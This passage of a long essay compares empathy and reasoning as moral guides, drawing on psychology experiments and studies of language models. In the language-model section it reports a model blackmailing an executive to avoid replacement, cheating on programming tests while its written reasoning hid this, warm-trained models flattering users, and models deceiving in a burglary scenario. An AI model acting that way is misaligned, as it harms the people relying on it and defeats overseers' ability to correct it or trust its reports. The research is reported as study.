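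Unlike a child, a language model learns from text by people who mostly cared about one another. It may acquire their moral distinctions without the experiences that taught people those distinctions. But it could then resemble Levy's anthropologist, who can describe which acts a society condemns without condemning them herself. If such a model sorted Blair's transgressions perfectly, the result would show even less about its concern for victims than the same result from an offender.

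Researchers could use simulated agents to run an experiment that nobody could run on children. They could give two learners the same explanations of why certain acts are wrong, but build homeostatic coupling into only one. They could then put both learners in a situation where they can cause a kind of harm that the explanations didn't cover. If only the coupled learner avoided the harm, that would be evidence that something like empathy helps a machine apply its moral lessons to new kinds of harm. If both avoided it, the explanations would have been enough for that kind of harm.

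## Does empathy mislead without principles?

Even if empathy helps children learn morality, it may be a poor guide for adults deciding whom to help. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues this about affective empathy in *Against Empathy* (2016). He does not object to cognitive empathy, and he is in favour of caring about people.

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person's suffering and leaves everyone else in the dark. People tend to point it at those who are close to them or like them. They also don't feel ten times worse when they read that an earthquake killed 2,000 people instead of 200. These biases can distort policy as well as charity. If a vaccine makes one child seriously ill, people will see her face on the news, but nobody can identify the children the vaccine saved. Voters who follow their empathy might end the programme, and more children would die.

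Bloom also thinks empathy can make people cruel, because those who feel a victim's pain may want to hurt whoever they blame for it. In an experiment he cites, by Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin, participants read about a student who was short of money and competing for a cash prize. They then chose how much hot sauce her rival would have to eat. They tended to choose more if the student was distressed about money, although the rival had nothing to do with her money problems.

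Bloom's alternative is "rational compassion", which means wanting people to do well without sharing their feelings, and using reason to work out how to help. This amounts to empathic concern guided by declarative moral reasoning. For example, a patient who is panicking about her heart does not need her doctor to panic too. Bloom draws on work by the neuroscientist Tania Singer and the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, who found that sharing people's suffering was draining but that warm concern for them was not.

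His proposal works only if concern is free of the faults he finds in shared feeling, or if reason can correct them.

### The girl on the waiting list

*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) tested whether empathy can lead people to act unfairly. Sixty students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old invented by the researchers, who had a slowly progressing terminal illness. An expensive drug could make the rest of her life much better, and she was on a charity's waiting list for help. The researchers told half the students to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how Sheri felt.

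Every student could then move Sheri into the group that would get help immediately. They knew that this would make children ahead of her wait longer, and that those children were ahead for reasons such as greater need or a shorter life expectancy. Of the students who had imagined her feelings, 73% moved her, compared with 33% of those who had listened objectively.

In a companion experiment, participants assigned a better and a worse task to two other people, and those who felt empathy for one of the two were more likely to favour that person. The participants who showed favouritism agreed with the others that this was less fair and less moral. They acted against a principle they held, like the language model that endorsed its charter but chose profit.

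The experiment counts less clearly against affective empathy. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson describes empathic concern as an emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. This is what Batson means by empathy, and it is much closer to what Bloom recommends than to what Bloom attacks. Bloom could reply that imagining Sheri's feelings made the students share her distress as well as care about her, and that the distress made them partial. The experiment can't rule that out, but it gives no reason to think that concern alone would have been impartial.

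Compassion can conflict with honesty too. Lupoli et al. (2017) had participants read a badly written essay and give the writer feedback. Participants led to feel compassion for the writer were more likely to tell a kind lie. Some kind lies may be justified, but a nurse who tells a worried patient that her test results look fine when they don't could deprive the patient of the chance to get treatment. Developers who train language models to be warmer face a similar risk. Compassion has enough faults of its own that rational compassion must rely mainly on reason to correct mistakes.

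### What happens when donors stop to think

Bloom's comparison of empathy to a spotlight draws heavily on research into the identified-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person than to people described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) studied what happens to this effect when people reason about it.

In the first study, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 for filling in a survey, then received a letter inviting them to donate any of it to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, and others had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. The table shows the average gifts.

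| | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson first | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. In another study, adding the statistics to Rokia's story had a similar effect, lowering the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In a further study, Small and colleagues had some participants solve arithmetic problems before reading the letter and asked others what they felt when they heard words such as "baby". The arithmetic group gave less to Rokia than the feelings group did, but the two groups' gifts to the statistical victims did not differ significantly.

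The researchers concluded that analytical thinking weakens strong sympathy but does not create sympathy where it is weak. Their evidence about sympathy itself was less direct. In the first study, people did not report significantly stronger feelings about Rokia than about the statistics, although without the lesson their gifts to her followed their feelings more closely.

Small and colleagues did not think that deliberation always makes people less generous. They cited an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues on subsidised treatment for people with AIDS. When a second task kept participants too busy to think, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness than to patients they did not blame. Without the distraction, liberals helped both groups of patients equally.

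These findings may not hold up. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the donation study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. Whether participants saw an identified victim explained essentially none of the variation in their donations. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 41 earlier results and estimated an average correlation of 0.002 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

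The evidence for other parts of Bloom's argument is mixed. In a replication of a related experiment, 1,835 Americans said how much of $5 they would give to save one sick child or eight. Names and photographs made no reliable difference, and people offered about the same for eight children as for one. They offered about a quarter of a standard deviation less to children with Russian names than to American children. The gifts were hypothetical and many people chose the full $5, which could have hidden some differences. Still, the results offer some support for Bloom's claims about numbers and similarity, but none for his claim about the single identified victim.

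Whether the original donation results or the replications are right, correcting a bias does not create concern for the people it left out. If the original results are right, reasoning can correct a bias and leave people worse off. A principle that demands only equal treatment can be satisfied by caring about nobody. Small and colleagues suggest that lopsided giving may be "second best", since people might otherwise keep the money they send to one appealing child. If the replications are right, donors showed no special generosity towards identified victims for reasoning to remove, and the best-known evidence that thinking makes donors callous does not hold up.

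### Organ donors and effective altruists

If empathy narrowed people's concern, the most empathic people should be among the most partial. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, studied two groups who do an unusual amount to help strangers. People in the first group had donated a kidney, and in a few cases also part of a liver or some bone marrow, to someone they didn't know. The second group were effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving that do the most good.

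| | Effective altruists (119) | Organ donors (65) | Controls (176) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of income given to charity | 15.6% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| Empathic concern | About the same as controls | Higher than controls | |
| Recognising emotions in written statements | Worse than controls | About the same as controls | |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Better than controls | Worse than controls | |
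| Other problems that test for biased reasoning | Better than controls | Better than controls | |

Both groups of altruists gave more money and volunteered more time than the controls, by 0.58 to 1.01 standard deviations. Participants also judged whether someone should help a friend or do more good for a stranger, divided money with people at various social distances, and chose between effective and ineffective charities. Group membership accounted for 10% to 18.5% of the variation in the results.

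Law and colleagues combined several measures into one score for empathy and another for reasoning, and tested whether each predicted helping after controlling for the other. In all three groups, people with higher empathy scores more strongly favoured helping others regardless of closeness. In both groups of altruists, people who scored higher on either empathy or reasoning chose effective charities more often. The combined empathy score did not significantly predict less helping in any group, but the reasoning score sometimes did. Effective altruists with higher reasoning scores reported giving a smaller share of their income.

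Reasoning and empathy also interacted. Among the controls, better reasoning was associated with giving effectiveness a higher priority in people with high empathy, but a lower priority in people with low empathy. This fits the idea that people use reasoning to serve what they already care about. However, the result comes from 21 exploratory analyses, only a few of which showed an interaction, and it needs replicating.

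The study is weaker evidence against Bloom than its title suggests. It is correlational, so it can't show that empathy made anyone more impartial. The empathy score combined empathic concern, awareness of one's own emotions and a lack of psychopathic traits. None of these directly measures sharing someone else's pain, and Bloom could count most of them as compassion. Law and colleagues also cite brain studies that compared people's responses to a stranger's pain with their responses to their own. The two were more alike in organ donors than in other people. These studies come closer to measuring the kind of empathy that Bloom rejects.

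People who donate a kidney to a stranger do not seem to get their impartiality from an unusual devotion to fairness. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, found that these donors were more concerned than other people about harm, but not about the other moral foundations in the study. The donors were also more in favour of helping everyone impartially, but no more in favour of harming some people to benefit others. This is evidence against the claim that empathy always needs strict principles to keep it fair. But such donors are rare, and most people with plenty of empathy never donate a kidney to a stranger.

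### Regulating empathy or replacing it

Law and colleagues argue that empathy is not inherently partial, and that people's attention, beliefs and motives can widen it as well as narrow it. Critics of Bloom add that experiments like the one with Sheri show that empathy can lead to unfair choices, but don't show that people's empathy is fixed. Hume's general point of view was already a method for regulating sympathy.

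Defenders of affective empathy concede quite a lot with this reply. If only unregulated empathy misleads, then people need something to regulate it with, and Bloom would say that they are then relying on reason for moral guidance. The remaining disagreement is practical. Bloom wants people to rely less on affective empathy, while its defenders want them to direct it better.

Perspective-taking is their main method. In 1997 Batson and other colleagues found that participants who imagined the feelings of one woman with AIDS, or one homeless man, then felt more positively about people with AIDS or homeless people in general. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model would predict this, because in it fondness for one outsider raises the weight given to all outsiders. But imagining Sheri's feelings, which is also perspective-taking, led most students to put her ahead of needier children. Perspective-taking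 may widen concern when the person imagined represents a neglected group, and narrow it when she is competing with others for the same help.

A second defence of empathy is that compassion may depend on it. Singer and Ricard studied people who presumably already had ordinary empathy when they practised compassion. Their work suggests that an adult can care about someone without continuing to share that person's distress. Neither their work nor the research on child development settles whether the adult could have come to care without ever having shared anyone's distress. This possibility matters less for machines if designers can build in concern directly, as Albarracin and colleagues did in their simulations.

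Bloom's opponents can also reply that reasoning is biased, just as he says empathy is. People look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and they explain away the faults of their own group more readily than those of others. Law and colleagues complain that critics of empathy often overlook this. Suppose a ward manager wants to spend less time with dying patients. She can argue that an hour with them prevents no deaths, and that the same hour would do more good elsewhere. The argument might be sound, but she is unlikely to check it carefully if it lets her avoid unpleasant visits. Hearing one of those patients ask where everyone has gone may make her reconsider it.

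### Veto, reweighting and redirection

Sheri's case can show how a principle might correct empathy in a machine. Suppose a robot runs the charity's waiting list and has one place to fill. It has heard Sheri's interview, but Omar, who is next in line, is only a name on the list. Sheri's need is 4 out of 10 and Omar's is 7. The robot gives Sheri's need a weight of 1, but gives the need of a child it hasn't heard from a weight of only 0.4. It multiplies need by weight and acts only if the result is above 3, which represents the effort of arranging help. These numbers are invented for illustration.

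| Correction | Sheri's total | Omar's total | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 1 = 4 | 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 | Helps Sheri |
| Veto on passing over a needier child | 4, but the rule forbids it | 2.8 | Helps nobody |
| Equal weights of 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | Helps nobody |
| Equal weights of 1 | 4 | 7 | Helps Omar |
| Hearing from Omar, which raises his weight to 0.8 | 4 | 5.6 | Helps Omar |

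A veto is the easiest correction to inspect, and it holds however upset Sheri is. It would also limit what someone could gain by exploiting the robot's concern, as defectors exploited the empathic agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a veto gives the robot no motive to help Omar, so its designers would have to add a duty to fill the place. It could also block a justified exception if Sheri's illness had suddenly worsened and the list was out of date. Goertzel and Bugaj's mature agent, which uses reason to decide when to act on empathy, would need some way to recognise such an exception.

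Reweighting removes the partiality, but the designers have to choose how high to set the weights as well as make them equal. With both weights at 0.4, the robot is as fair as it is with both at 1, but it does nothing for either child, much like the donors who gave less to Rokia after their lesson. Reweighting also requires a weight that someone can change. Yoshida and Man's agents have one, whereas Hume admitted that people often correct their language without changing their feelings.

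Redirection means using the principle to direct the robot's attention. Before it moves anyone up the list, the robot has to hear from the children who would wait longer. Hearing from Omar could give it a motive to help him, and it might also learn that his need is greater than the list suggests. Nobody has shown that redirection would work in Sheri's case, because the students never heard from the other children. It could easily fail if Omar were shy, because the robot would still choose Sheri unless hearing from him raised his weight above about 0.57.

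The robot could combine redirection with equal weights, using the interviews to learn what each child needs and ignoring how appealing each child is. It would then use the interviews for cognitive empathy and take its motive to help from the weights, as Bloom might prefer. But the designers would still want the robot to notice when a child's distress doesn't fit her score, because the score may be wrong. And if the list had several thousand names, the robot would have to choose whom to listen to, and that choice could also favour children like Sheri.

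## What language models show about reasoning and warmth

Language models are a richer test case than the earlier examples. The robot that runs Sheri's waiting list is invented, and the agents that shared food had only a few numbers to weigh. Language models can argue about Heinz and the drug in philosophical terms, and they can console someone whose mother has just died. Researchers can also change one of these abilities and compare the model's behaviour with that of an unaltered copy, which they can't do with a person. For example, they can have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, or fine-tune it to sound kinder.

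A model could learn the language of moral reasoning and concern from its training text even if nothing like either one affected its decisions. Studies that grade only a model's words are therefore weaker evidence than studies that also record what it chooses.

### High scores on Kohlberg's scale

The psychologist James Rest turned Kohlberg's interviews into a questionnaire called the Defining Issues Test. People read a dilemma, decide what should happen, rate twelve considerations, and rank the four they find most important. A post-conventional consideration, meaning one typical of Stage 5 or 6, earns 4 points if they rank it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. The score is the total times ten, so someone whose first and third choices are the only post-conventional ones scores 10 × (4 + 2), or 60.

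In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023), Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues gave seven models five of Rest's dilemmas and four new ones that could not have been in their training data. GPT-3 scored 29.84, slightly below the 30.56 expected from random ranking, and often picked the first, third, fifth and seventh statements on the list. GPT-4 scored 55.68. In surveys, average adults score between 40 and 46 and graduate students between 53 and 63. In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023), ChatGPT scored 45.83 on a simplified version of the test, a little below the undergraduate median of 50.

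Performance varied widely between dilemmas, which the averages do not show. Every model did poorly on the dilemma of whether to report an escaped prisoner who had since led an exemplary life. GPT-4 also did poorly on a new dilemma about Rajesh, a teacher who can rent a room near his school only if he hides from his vegetarian neighbours that he eats meat.

The questionnaire supplies the considerations, so a model only has to recognise the impressive ones. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 13 newer models write their own answers to six dilemmas, including Heinz's. Other language models then judged the stage of each answer.

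| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Larger models scored slightly higher, but even the smallest averaged above Stage 5. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suspect that rewarding talk of rights and dignity during training has taught the models how mature moral arguments sound, without the development that normally leads people to make them.

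The suspicion is reasonable, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The judges were trained similarly to the models they graded, so they may overrate the same vocabulary, and no human graders checked them. They put 31% of answers at Stage 6, which Kohlberg's own programme had dropped. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For example, one passage places every model entirely in Stages 5 and 6, while the table puts 14% of answers lower. Kasat and colleagues also criticise the models for staying at the same stage whatever the dilemma, although Kohlberg would have expected a person to do much the same.

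Kasat and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with their choices. The two were strongly associated overall, but some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps, while two models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, had the smallest. These gaps are hard to interpret because a choice such as "Heinz should not steal" does not belong to any stage on Kohlberg's scale.

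Giving models a choice in which they must give something up to help others is a clearer test of whether good arguments predict good conduct.

### What more reasoning did to cooperation

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, did this with economic games. Their title comes from a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster gave more to a shared project. (A 2017 replication by 21 laboratories found no overall effect of time pressure on giving, so the pattern may not hold for people.)

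In their Public Goods Game, four players start with 100 points each and decide at the same time whether to keep them or put them into a common pot. The pot doubles and is split equally. A player who contributes her 100 points gets 50 back and each of the other three gets 50, so she loses 50 and the others gain 150 in total. Everyone ends up with 200 if all contribute and 100 if nobody does.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado had it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

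They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played the Public Goods Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a Dictator Game 100 times each. In the Dictator Game, the model decides how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given in Dictator Game | Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma | Contribution in Public Goods Game |
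|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the gap varied widely. In the first three rows, the two models also had different training, which could explain part of the gap. The Claude row compares one model with reasoning on and off, and cooperation fell by only 4 to 9 percentage points. GPT-4o's step-by-step trials also used a single model, but the drop was large.

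Li and Shirado also let models spend points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. o1 therefore did less to enforce fairness, as well as giving less, but the reasoning models did not become hostile. Results for the other model families were less consistent. DeepSeek R1 punished slightly more often than V3 in this game, but less often than V3 when the punisher was also the victim.

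Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and the partners gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%.

Reasoning may not itself make models selfish. The instructions described the points and said that preferable strategies were uncertain, but they never told the players what to want. One of GPT-4o's five-step plans nevertheless ended with a step about ensuring its self-interest. The model may have picked up that aim from textbooks, where players in such games usually try to win as many points as they can. If a player counted each of the others' points half as much as its own, it would weigh losing 50 points against a gain worth 75, and careful calculation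 would lead it to contribute. The reasoning therefore seems to have served a goal the model had already assumed, much as Hume would have expected.

The study changed how much the models reasoned but not how much weight they gave to others, so it can't show what reasoning would do for a model that cared about the other players. Its models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 models struggled to cooperate in a version of the game where players could join an institution that allowed sanctions, while some ordinary models cooperated consistently. This result supports the finding for o1 but doesn't extend it to newer models.

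DeepSeek R1 appears in both the stage tests and the games. Kasat and colleagues put its arguments at stage 5.33 on average and found its reasons and choices unusually consistent. It never cooperated in 200 trials of Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Game. GPT-4o had a slightly lower average stage, 5.22, but cooperated almost every time. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and keeping points in a game with strangers is not a serious wrong. But a model can evidently score high on Kohlberg's scale without being willing to give anything up for others.

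### Models trained to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to be warmer. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and the facts, then fine-tuned the models on the results. They asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

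The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average.

| Questions | Increase in errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to agree with users at the expense of the truth. When users stated a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher.

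Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations.

- The warm models might simply have become less capable. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- Their safety training might have worn off. They refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- Their answers were shorter, and short answers contain more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, the increase was still 7.0 points.
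- Any fine-tuning on these conversations might do damage. Three models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold, concise style did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

The cold comparison is the most important of these, but Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Training on concise, information-focused replies could make a model more careful about facts, which might hide damage done by the fine-tuning itself. Training a model on the unaltered conversations would give a better comparison.

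Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with three models in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. They trained one copy of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The copies trained on the original replies often got worse too. Llama's score on a test of common falsehoods, for example, fell 9 percentage points with either version. Shi and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

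Their results show that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy without changing tone. But they used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, so the fine-tuning itself could do more harm to accuracy. They also made the questions on common falsehoods and medicine multiple choice, which gave models less chance to be tactful than the free answers Ibrahim and colleagues asked for. Both teams used open questions for general knowledge, and the results there were mixed.

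| General knowledge, correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Original replies | 64% | 49% | 35% |
| Warm replies | 60% | 45% | 44% |

Warmth cost Llama and Qwen another 4 points each, while DeepSeek did better with warm replies than with the original ones.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues also counts against the title of their paper. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and compared uniformly warm replies with replies whose tone suited the subject: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered the honesty score by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. Adapting the tone lowered the score by 8 points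 in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek, and raised it by 20 in Qwen. The experiment included no neutral version for comparison, but uniform warmth was clearly worse than the adapted tone on this test.

Together, the two studies suggest that both the conversations and the tone can do harm, and that the harm from tone depends on where a model uses it. Instructions alone had similarly uneven effects. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm with everyone lowered its general-knowledge score from 73% to 62%, but telling it to save warmth for emotional subjects produced its best score on that test. The instruction to be warm with everyone raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its medical reasoning score. Shi and colleagues think the long instruction may have helped Llama organise its working, an effect largely unrelated to warmth.

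### A friendly tone and concern for the user

Neither team trained its models to care about anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the instructions they gave GPT-4o, which were to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", reassure users, validate their feelings, say "we", and change only the style.

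Suppose a patient writes that she feels low today and that a week without her heart drug can't do any harm. A model trained for warmth may tell her that she deserves a break. A model with empathic concern, like a close friend, would tell her that stopping is dangerous, even if it said so gently. It would treat her sadness as a reason for more care, because a sad user may be in more danger if she acts on a wrong answer. The warm models' error rates instead rose most with sad users. Their failures are evidence about models that sound concerned but lack empathic concern.

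Real concern might not have made the models accurate. Lupoli and colleagues found that people who feel compassion for a bad writer tell more kind lies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to combine warmth with inaccuracy from people, either because people who write warmly tend to avoid contradicting each other or because the people who rate models' answers prefer a pleasant reply to a correct one. If so, concern and flattery may occur together in the training text, and developers would have to separate them deliberately.

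Measures of empathy in language models usually do not separate reasoning from warmth. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) ask users how well a model understood and supported them, and deliberately ignore what happens inside it. In 695 conversations with 109 office workers, users particularly valued replies that showed an understanding of their situation and were tailored to it, and one poor reply was enough to lower a whole conversation's rating. This is a sensible way to find out whether people feel understood, but it can't show whether the model would give them bad news.

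Giving a model a personality is another way to change its tone. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that models playing more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of the 13 models tested. But models were often less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none, and in one model the more agreeable characters were less sycophantic. A character may give a model something to be consistent with besides the user's opinion. A developer might therefore do better to describe a kind and honest nurse than to ask for a kind tone.

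### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

In 2026, Anthropic researchers looked beyond the tone that users see for something closer to a functional counterpart of feeling, and published the results as *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from happiness to brooding. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and found a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They could then look for these patterns in other conversations, and use a technique called steering to strengthen or weaken a pattern and see what changed.

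In one test, the model acted as a company's e-mail assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made blackmail more common, and strengthening the pattern for calm made it less common. Strengthening desperation also made the model cheat more on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In some of these cases, its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a reader would have seen no sign of the desperation.

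These experiments come closer than the warmth studies to showing that something like feeling can affect moral conduct, because the researchers changed the patterns directly without changing the model's instructions. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the pattern for loving feelings became active before and during the reply. This resembles empathic concern more than affective empathy. But strengthening positive patterns such as love and happiness made the model more sycophantic, while weakening them made it harsher. The conflict between kindness and honesty that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models' replies therefore also appears in the model's internal patterns.

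There are several reasons for caution. The researchers derived the patterns from stories about fictional characters, so a pattern for desperation may represent what the model knows about desperate people and how they behave. Steering shows that this knowledge can influence the model's choices, but not that the model is in a lasting emotional state, and the researchers found that the patterns mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current text. Whether a model feels anything is a separate question. Steering may also make the patterns stronger than they ever become naturally, and may have unintended effects on the model. Anthropic also studied its own model, and outsiders cannot apply the same methods to Claude because they lack access to its internal activity.

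The study showed that a desperate pattern can redirect a model's reasoning, but it leaves open whether reasoning can regulate such a pattern, as Hume's general point of view was meant to regulate sympathy. To test this, the researchers would have had to vary the reasoning as well.

### Making self and other more alike

In 2024 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues, most of them at AE Studio, tried to give language models something like shared feeling through a fine-tuning method they called self-other overlap. They argued that an agent has to represent itself and its victim differently to deceive, and that unusually altruistic people seem to represent other people's pain much as they represent their own.

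Researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about a language model and the other about someone else. They then fine-tuned the model to make its internal activity more similar for the two sentences in each pair. The training did not reward honest answers or mention deception.

In a test of this result, the model reads that Bob wants to steal a valuable object. One room contains that object and another contains a cheap one, and the model has to say which room it would recommend to him. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

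| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The models deceived much less after training, a large drop especially for a method that never rewarded honesty, and they did about as well on general tasks as before. But most people would lie to a burglar, and would be right to. The honest model leaves the owner of the valuable object worse off. If the training had produced concern for others, the model would have had to weigh the interests of Bob, the burglar, against the owner's, and the test gave it no credit for protecting the owner.

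The method could also weaken the distinction between self and other that separates empathy from emotional contagion. A model that represented itself and its user too similarly might mistake its own aims for the user's, or stop lying only because it had lost track of what Bob knew and wanted. Carauleanu and colleagues recognized this risk and checked that their models could still answer simple questions about what another person believed. That rules out a complete loss of the distinction, but not subtler confusion.

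Wyrick, who studied similar overlap in small networks, also found separate units for self-preservation, tactical help and help influenced by empathy. If larger models work anything like this, bringing their representations of self and other closer together might strengthen only one of these, or might strengthen self-preservation along with helping.

### An experiment that varies both

Li and Shirado varied the amount of reasoning but not concern. Ibrahim and colleagues varied tone, and the emotion and overlap studies varied internal patterns, but they did not vary the amount of reasoning. None of these studies can show whether reasoning and concern support each other. Albarracin and colleagues varied both in simple game-playing agents and found that better prediction helped only when the agents already had some concern. Nobody has done the equivalent in a language model.

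Such an experiment would need four copies of one model. Two would be trained to show concern for the people they deal with, and two would get the same amount of neutral training, which the dispute over warmth shows is necessary. In each pair, one copy would answer at once and the other would reason at length first. The training for concern should reward good outcomes for a simulated person, such as a patient being well a week later, and not whether the person liked the reply. Every training reply should also have the same plain tone, so that the copies don't learn friendliness instead of concern.

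The researchers could then test all four copies on the sad patient who wants to stop her heart drug, on the Public Goods Game, and on Sheri's waiting list. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral training | 40% good choices | 35% |
| Training for concern | 55% | 75% |

In this example, reasoning alone lowers the neutral copy's rate of good choices by 5 percentage points, and concern alone raises it by 15. If the two effects added up, the copy with both would make good choices 50% of the time. It reaches 75%, which would mean that reasoning improves the choices of a model that already gives weight to others and slightly worsens those of a model that doesn't. A result of about 50% would mean that the two work independently, and a lower result that they interfere with each other.

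A quicker version could use steering. Researchers could replay Li and Shirado's games with a pattern for loving feelings turned up or down and the reasoning switched on or off. The results would be harder to interpret, since turning up that pattern also seems to increase flattery.

The average could also hide differences between the tests. The copy with both concern and reasoning might warn the patient and contribute to the common pot, but still move Sheri ahead of Omar because it had been given her interview and not his. In that case, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a written principle of fairness as a third factor.

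## Can a machine without felt emotion be morally competent?

Suppose someone ran that experiment, and the model trained for both concern and reasoning warned the sad patient every time and put Omar ahead of Sheri. A critic could still object that the model feels nothing. The critic might mean that the model's good behaviour won't last, that it behaves well but not for moral reasons, or that nobody can hold it responsible.

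Good behaviour, good reasons and moral responsibility do not always occur together, even in people. A nurse who is kind only while an inspector is on the ward behaves well that day, but for a poor reason. A three-year-old who brings his crying sister a blanket may act for a good reason, but nobody holds him responsible as they would an adult. Moral competence requires good behaviour and some response to reasons, but it does not obviously require that anyone can blame the agent.

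"Feeling" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A state, such as the pain of a burn, is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A robot could detect damage to its arm and use that information to plan its next movement without feeling pain.

### Psychopaths and appearances

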